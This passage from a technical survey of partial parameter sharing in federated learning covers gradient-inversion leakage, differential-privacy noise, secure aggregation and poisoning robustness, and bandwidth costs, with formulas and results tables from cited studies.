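Few studies have directly measured what a shared extractor reveals when the head stays private. *FedeCouple* (2025) compared several methods under gradient inversion, but it describes FedPer as uploading its classifier, which is the part FedPer keeps private. Its results therefore can't show how much a private head protects.

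In the same comparison, clients leaked more when they sent class averages along with gradients. FedProto clients send only the averages, called prototypes, so this doesn't show that FedProto leaks more than layer sharing. But the server can still see from the prototypes which classes a client has, and if a client has only one image of a class, the prototype is that image's feature vector. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that search for an input whose features match a given vector. The search is much easier if the server has the feature extractor, which FedProto clients don't share.

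Adapters also reduce the information in an update, but they don't remove the risk. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that attackers could reconstruct low-resolution images from LoRA updates, but not high-resolution ones. *MineGrad* (2026), a study of attacks on LoRA, finds that the smaller gradient makes inversion harder. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different images can produce nearly the same LoRA gradient, including versions of the right image with its patches in the wrong order. Much of this ambiguity disappeared when the server chose a vision transformer with extra trainable parameters for patch positions. In tests on CIFAR-10 with one image per update, the mean squared error of the reconstructions fell about tenfold.

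It may also matter which LoRA matrix clients share. If a layer has input *x* and the gradient at its output is *g*, the gradients for the two matrices are

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{B}} = g\,(\mathbf{A}x)^\top, \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{A}} = (\mathbf{B}^\top g)\,x^\top$$

With 1,000 inputs and rank 8, the gradient for **B** contains only the eight numbers in **A***x*, up to a common scale, while every row of the gradient for **A** is a multiple of the whole input. By this reasoning, FedSA-LoRA, which shares **A**, could leak more about a single example than FFA-LoRA, which shares **B**. Averaging over many examples would make individual inputs harder to recover from either gradient.

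The risk to a client also depends on what the server does. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes a server that follows the protocol and analyzes the updates from one that alters the model to make it leak more. Altering the model can reveal much more, but clients that inspect the model may notice. The server in Badiya and colleagues' tests falls between these two, since it follows the protocol but uses a leaky design from the start.

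### Adding noise only to the shared extractor

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, whatever attack they use. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of data that differ in one client's data. A randomized training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

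A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a result that has a 10% chance without Anna's data can have at most a 27% chance with it. With ε = 10, the formula allows her data to multiply the chance by up to about 22,000, so it hardly limits anything. In a weaker version, *D* and *D*′ differ in only one record, which protects any one of Anna's photographs but not her whole collection.

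To achieve this, the server shortens every update *u*ᵢ to a length of at most ζ and adds random noise to the average of *s* updates:

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{s}\text{clip}(u_i;\zeta) + \sigma\zeta W\right)$$

*W* contains an independent standard normal number for each parameter, and σ sets the amount of noise. With *D* parameters, the noise has a length of about σζ√*D*/*s*. For 100 clients and σ = ζ = 1, that is 10 for a million parameters and 1 for 10,000, while the average update has a length of at most 1. Sharing far fewer parameters therefore reduces the damage from noise, but leaving only a small head out of the shared part of a large network barely changes this length.

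*Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason to keep the head private. When clients have different data, they send different changes to a fully shared model even at its best point. Suppose three clients send changes of +6, −3 and −3 for one parameter, which cancel. Clipping to a length of 1 turns these into +1, −1 and −1, and their average moves the model away from the best point. A larger clipping bound avoids this but requires more noise. If private heads account for the differences between clients, the changes to the extractor shrink during training and a small bound does less harm.

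CENTAUR follows FedRep, but the server clips each client's change to the extractor and adds noise to the average. The heads get no noise because clients never release them.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with protection for each client's whole dataset. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. PPSGD is an earlier method that also keeps some parts of the model private but takes only one step on each part per round.

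| Dataset | Clients | Classes per client | Training alone | Full sharing with noise, then head tuning | PPSGD | CENTAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2 | 74.1 | 57.0 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 5 | 39.2 | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.5 |
| EMNIST | 2,000 | 5 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

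Training alone is a strong baseline here because clients that send nothing need no noise. Only CENTAUR beat it in every test, and by just two to five points, so clients gain little from cooperating at this level of privacy. Collins and colleagues found that even without noise, private heads don't always beat training alone.

Shen and colleagues also analyze a linear version in which all clients have the same true extractor and noiseless labels. With *d* inputs and *n* clients, CENTAUR can reach any combination of error and ε whose product is at least on the order of *d*/*n*. The best earlier result required *d*^1.5/*n*. For 100 inputs, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants and logarithms.

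The guarantee covers the extractor that the server releases, so it protects a client from other clients and outsiders, but not from a server that reads the individual updates before adding noise. Shen and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy or replaced by a cryptographic protocol. A client that published its own head would need separate protection for it.

Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the server, because each client adds noise before it sends anything. However, this reduces accuracy. If each of 100 clients adds as much noise as the server would have added to the sum, the average contains ten times as much noise as it would have if the server had added it.

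### Secure aggregation also hides attackers

Clients can add less noise if the server sees only the sum of their updates. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020) uses a simple encryption scheme to ensure this. Each client adds a secret number to its value, and the secret numbers add up to zero. Suppose three clients have the values 2, 3 and 4 and the secret numbers 5, −8 and 3. The server receives 7, −5 and 7. It can learn nothing about any one client from these numbers, but their sum is 9, the same as for the original values.

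Krum, the median and FLTrust all need individual updates, so a server that receives only the sum can't apply them in their usual form. Private heads and Simple-Tuning still work because clients carry them out. This is an argument for partial sharing in federations that use secure aggregation, even though partial sharing stops only some attacks.

Letting each client choose which parameters to share weakens secure aggregation. If only one client sends a layer, the sum for that layer is that client's update. To prevent this, the server would have to drop layers that too few clients send, or make all clients share the same layers.

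Kerkouche and colleagues showed how hiding updates can help an attacker. In their basic method, SignFed, clients send only the sign of each change, +1 or −1, and the server follows the majority. A malicious client can't scale up its update, because the server rejects any other value. In the private version, clients add noise to the signs and encrypt the result, so the server can no longer check the values. Malicious clients in the experiment left out the noise and multiplied their signs by 5,000.

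In another attack, malicious clients labelled images of the digit 5 as 7. When 10% of clients were malicious, the model without noise and encryption still recognized 97% of fives, but the model with both recognized none at any of the three privacy levels, from ε = 1 to ε = 4. The overall accuracy of the model with both was 89%, about the same as without an attack, so checking only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

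The experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise and encryption, but a calculation helps distinguish them. The paper's traffic figures imply a network of 1.66 million parameters. With 100 clients and σ = 1, an honest client's noise then has a standard deviation of about 129 per parameter. A server that could read individual messages would easily detect values of 5,000 but not a value of 129, even though that counts for as much as the signs of 129 honest clients. Encryption therefore allows the attack that uses values of 5,000, but even without encryption, noise could hide one that uses values near 129.

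### Privacy noise can weaken or help poisoning

The clipping step in differential privacy also limits how far one client can move the model, and the added noise can weaken a backdoor. FLAME uses both clipping and noise as defenses. Naseri and colleagues found in 2022 that both local and central differential privacy reduced backdoors, according to *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

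Their own tests of untargeted poisoning, which used 20 clients and three training methods with local differential privacy, had the opposite result. Without robust aggregation, two malicious clients could raise the error rate on MNIST from about 5% to 89%. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean helped, but less as the noise increased. At ε = 0.75, one or two malicious clients were enough for a highly effective attack on two of the three methods, even with robust aggregation.

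One of these two methods, PrivateFL, is a form of partial sharing, since each client keeps a layer that preprocesses its inputs and uploads the rest of the model. It was about as vulnerable as the method without a private layer. The third method, LDP-FL, lets clients send only one of two values for each parameter, much like SignFed. With Multi-Krum, it withstood more attackers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where 20% to 25% of clients had to be malicious to do serious damage, compared with 5% to 10% on CIFAR-10.

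Noise probably weakens robust aggregation because it makes honest updates differ more. Under (*f*, κ)-robustness, the server's squared error can be as large as κ times the honest clients' disagreement. Noise with variance τ² in each of *D* parameters adds about *D*τ² to that disagreement. An attacker can then send a harmful update that is no further from the others than an honest one is. Sharing fewer parameters should reduce this problem, though none of these tests measured that effect.

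The main results show less about strong privacy than they appear to. For the two vulnerable methods, ε was 13 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 85 on CIFAR-10, which guarantees almost no privacy even for a single record. The data were also nearly the same on every client (α = 500), and the strongest attackers could read honest clients' messages. The separate tests at ε = 0.75 are therefore more relevant to strong privacy.

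These findings can all be true. A backdoor has to survive clipping and noise in a model that still works, whereas untargeted poisoning only has to stop the model from learning, and heavy noise already comes close to doing that. Kerkouche and colleagues' backdoors did well because encryption stopped the server from enforcing any limit on update size.

Noise has mixed effects on robustness to adversarial examples too. In *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Han, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021) found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that as noise increased, models first became more robust to a one-step attack, then less robust. They measured robustness by how much the attack changed a model's predictions, so an inaccurate model could still score well.

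### A private head saves almost no bandwidth

If *K* clients take part in each of *T* rounds, the total traffic is

$$\text{total bits} = T \times K \times \left(P_{\text{up}}\,b_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}\,b_{\text{down}}\right)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters that a client sends or receives and *b* is the number of bits for each. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Its head turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, which takes 512 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 5,130 parameters. At 32 bits each, the full model is 44 megabytes and the head is 0.02. Over 100 rounds with ten clients, full sharing moves 88 gigabytes in both directions, and keeping the head private saves 0.04 gigabytes, or 0.05%.

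The saving grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the head would have 513,000 parameters, more than 4% of the network. Keeping more layers private also saves more. In VGG11, sharing six convolutional layers instead of all eight removes about half of the convolutional parameters from each upload.

### Sending one layer at a time

Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose leakage test appears above, designed FedPart mainly to save bandwidth. In most rounds, clients train and send a single layer and keep the others frozen. They start with the layer nearest the input, move one layer deeper every two rounds, and start over after the output layer. Before each cycle, they train and send the whole network for five rounds. Every client ends up with the same model, so no layer stays permanently private.

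They explain that this can improve accuracy because averaging separately trained layers breaks the fit between them. With full sharing, training steps became much larger just after each averaging, as if the layers had to readjust. If only one layer changes, the frozen layers constrain it, and clients' versions of it fit together better.

The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 with 40 clients and evenly distributed data, after the same number of rounds. Tiny-ImageNet has photographs in 200 classes. The last row gives the total upload in gigabytes, which is almost the same for all three datasets. The paper describes these totals as per client, but they match the size of the network only if they cover all 40 clients.

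| | Full sharing, 1 cycle | Full sharing, 3 cycles | FedPart, 1 cycle | FedPart, 2 cycles | FedPart, 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.4 | 61.7 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| Upload (GB) | 82 | 247 | 12 | 25 | 37 |

For the same number of rounds, FedPart cut uploads by 85% and computation by 27%. It saved less bandwidth when the goal was to reach a given accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FedPart needed three cycles to come close to the accuracy that full sharing reached in one, so it saved 55%. On CIFAR-100, it passed full sharing's one-cycle accuracy in its second cycle, saving 70%.

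Most of the remaining traffic comes from the full rounds. In one cycle, a client sends the whole model five times and then each layer twice, so the full rounds account for five of the equivalent of seven complete models. Leaving out the full rounds before the first cycle lowered accuracy by three to four points in tests with a smaller network.

FedPart also worked with moderately uneven data (α = 1). On the smaller network, it ended one point ahead of full sharing on CIFAR-10, two points ahead on CIFAR-100 and three points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. But full sharing with ResNet-18 did not improve on Tiny-ImageNet after the first cycle, so some of FedPart's lead there may reflect poor training of the full model.

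### Extra rounds, positions and downloads reduce the savings

The next table applies the formula to ResNet-18 with ten classes. It shows the average traffic per client per round in both directions, and the factor by which the number of rounds would have to increase to cancel the saving.

| What clients exchange | Traffic per round (MB) | Extra rounds that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88 | – |
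| Everything except the head | 87.96 | 1.0005 times |
| The largest half of the changes, full model back | 67 | 1.3 times |
| Signs only, full model back | 45 | 1.9 times |
| A random 30% | 26 | 3.3 times |
| One layer at a time, with full rounds as in FedPart | 13 | 6.7 times |
| About 2,000 prototype values | 0.016 | 5,500 times |

When clients send a random subset of parameters, as in PSO-Fed, they don't need to send the positions if the client and the server generate the same random choice. When clients send their largest changes instead, they must also send the positions. Marking each parameter as sent or not sent takes one bit per parameter, which adds little to the upload when clients send half of them. Different clients also choose different parameters, so the server may have to send nearly the whole model back.

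The download also limits how much bandwidth SignFed saves. Kerkouche and colleagues report that sending signs cut the average upload on CIFAR-10 from 205 to 6.6 megabytes per client over the whole training, while accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. But the server still sent complete 32-bit models to the clients, so two-way traffic per round fell by only about half. Adding privacy protection reduced the upload saving, since the noisy, encrypted signs took 21 or 22 bits each instead of one.

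Smaller uploads may require more rounds, depending on the task. In Lari and colleagues' simulations, sending 20% of the parameters hardly changed the error when the server used the median, so nearly all of the bandwidth saving remained, though those models had only 50 parameters. In the CIFAR-10 test of FedPart, tripling the rounds offset much of the saving.

Prototypes are so small that extra rounds add little traffic. But the clients in Tan and colleagues' test of FedProto started from a pretrained network, which real clients would have to download first. That 44-megabyte download is as large as 5,500 prototype uploads.

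The initial download matters even more for language models. The adapters that Chen and colleagues describe for LLaMA2-7B-Chat have 16.8 million parameters, or 67 megabytes at 32 bits. If ten clients send and receive them for 20 rounds, the total traffic is about 27 gigabytes, compared with almost 11 terabytes for the full model. But each client also needs a copy of the frozen model, which is 27 gigabytes at the same precision. Sending it to all ten clients takes about 270 gigabytes, ten times as much as exchanging the adapters throughout training.
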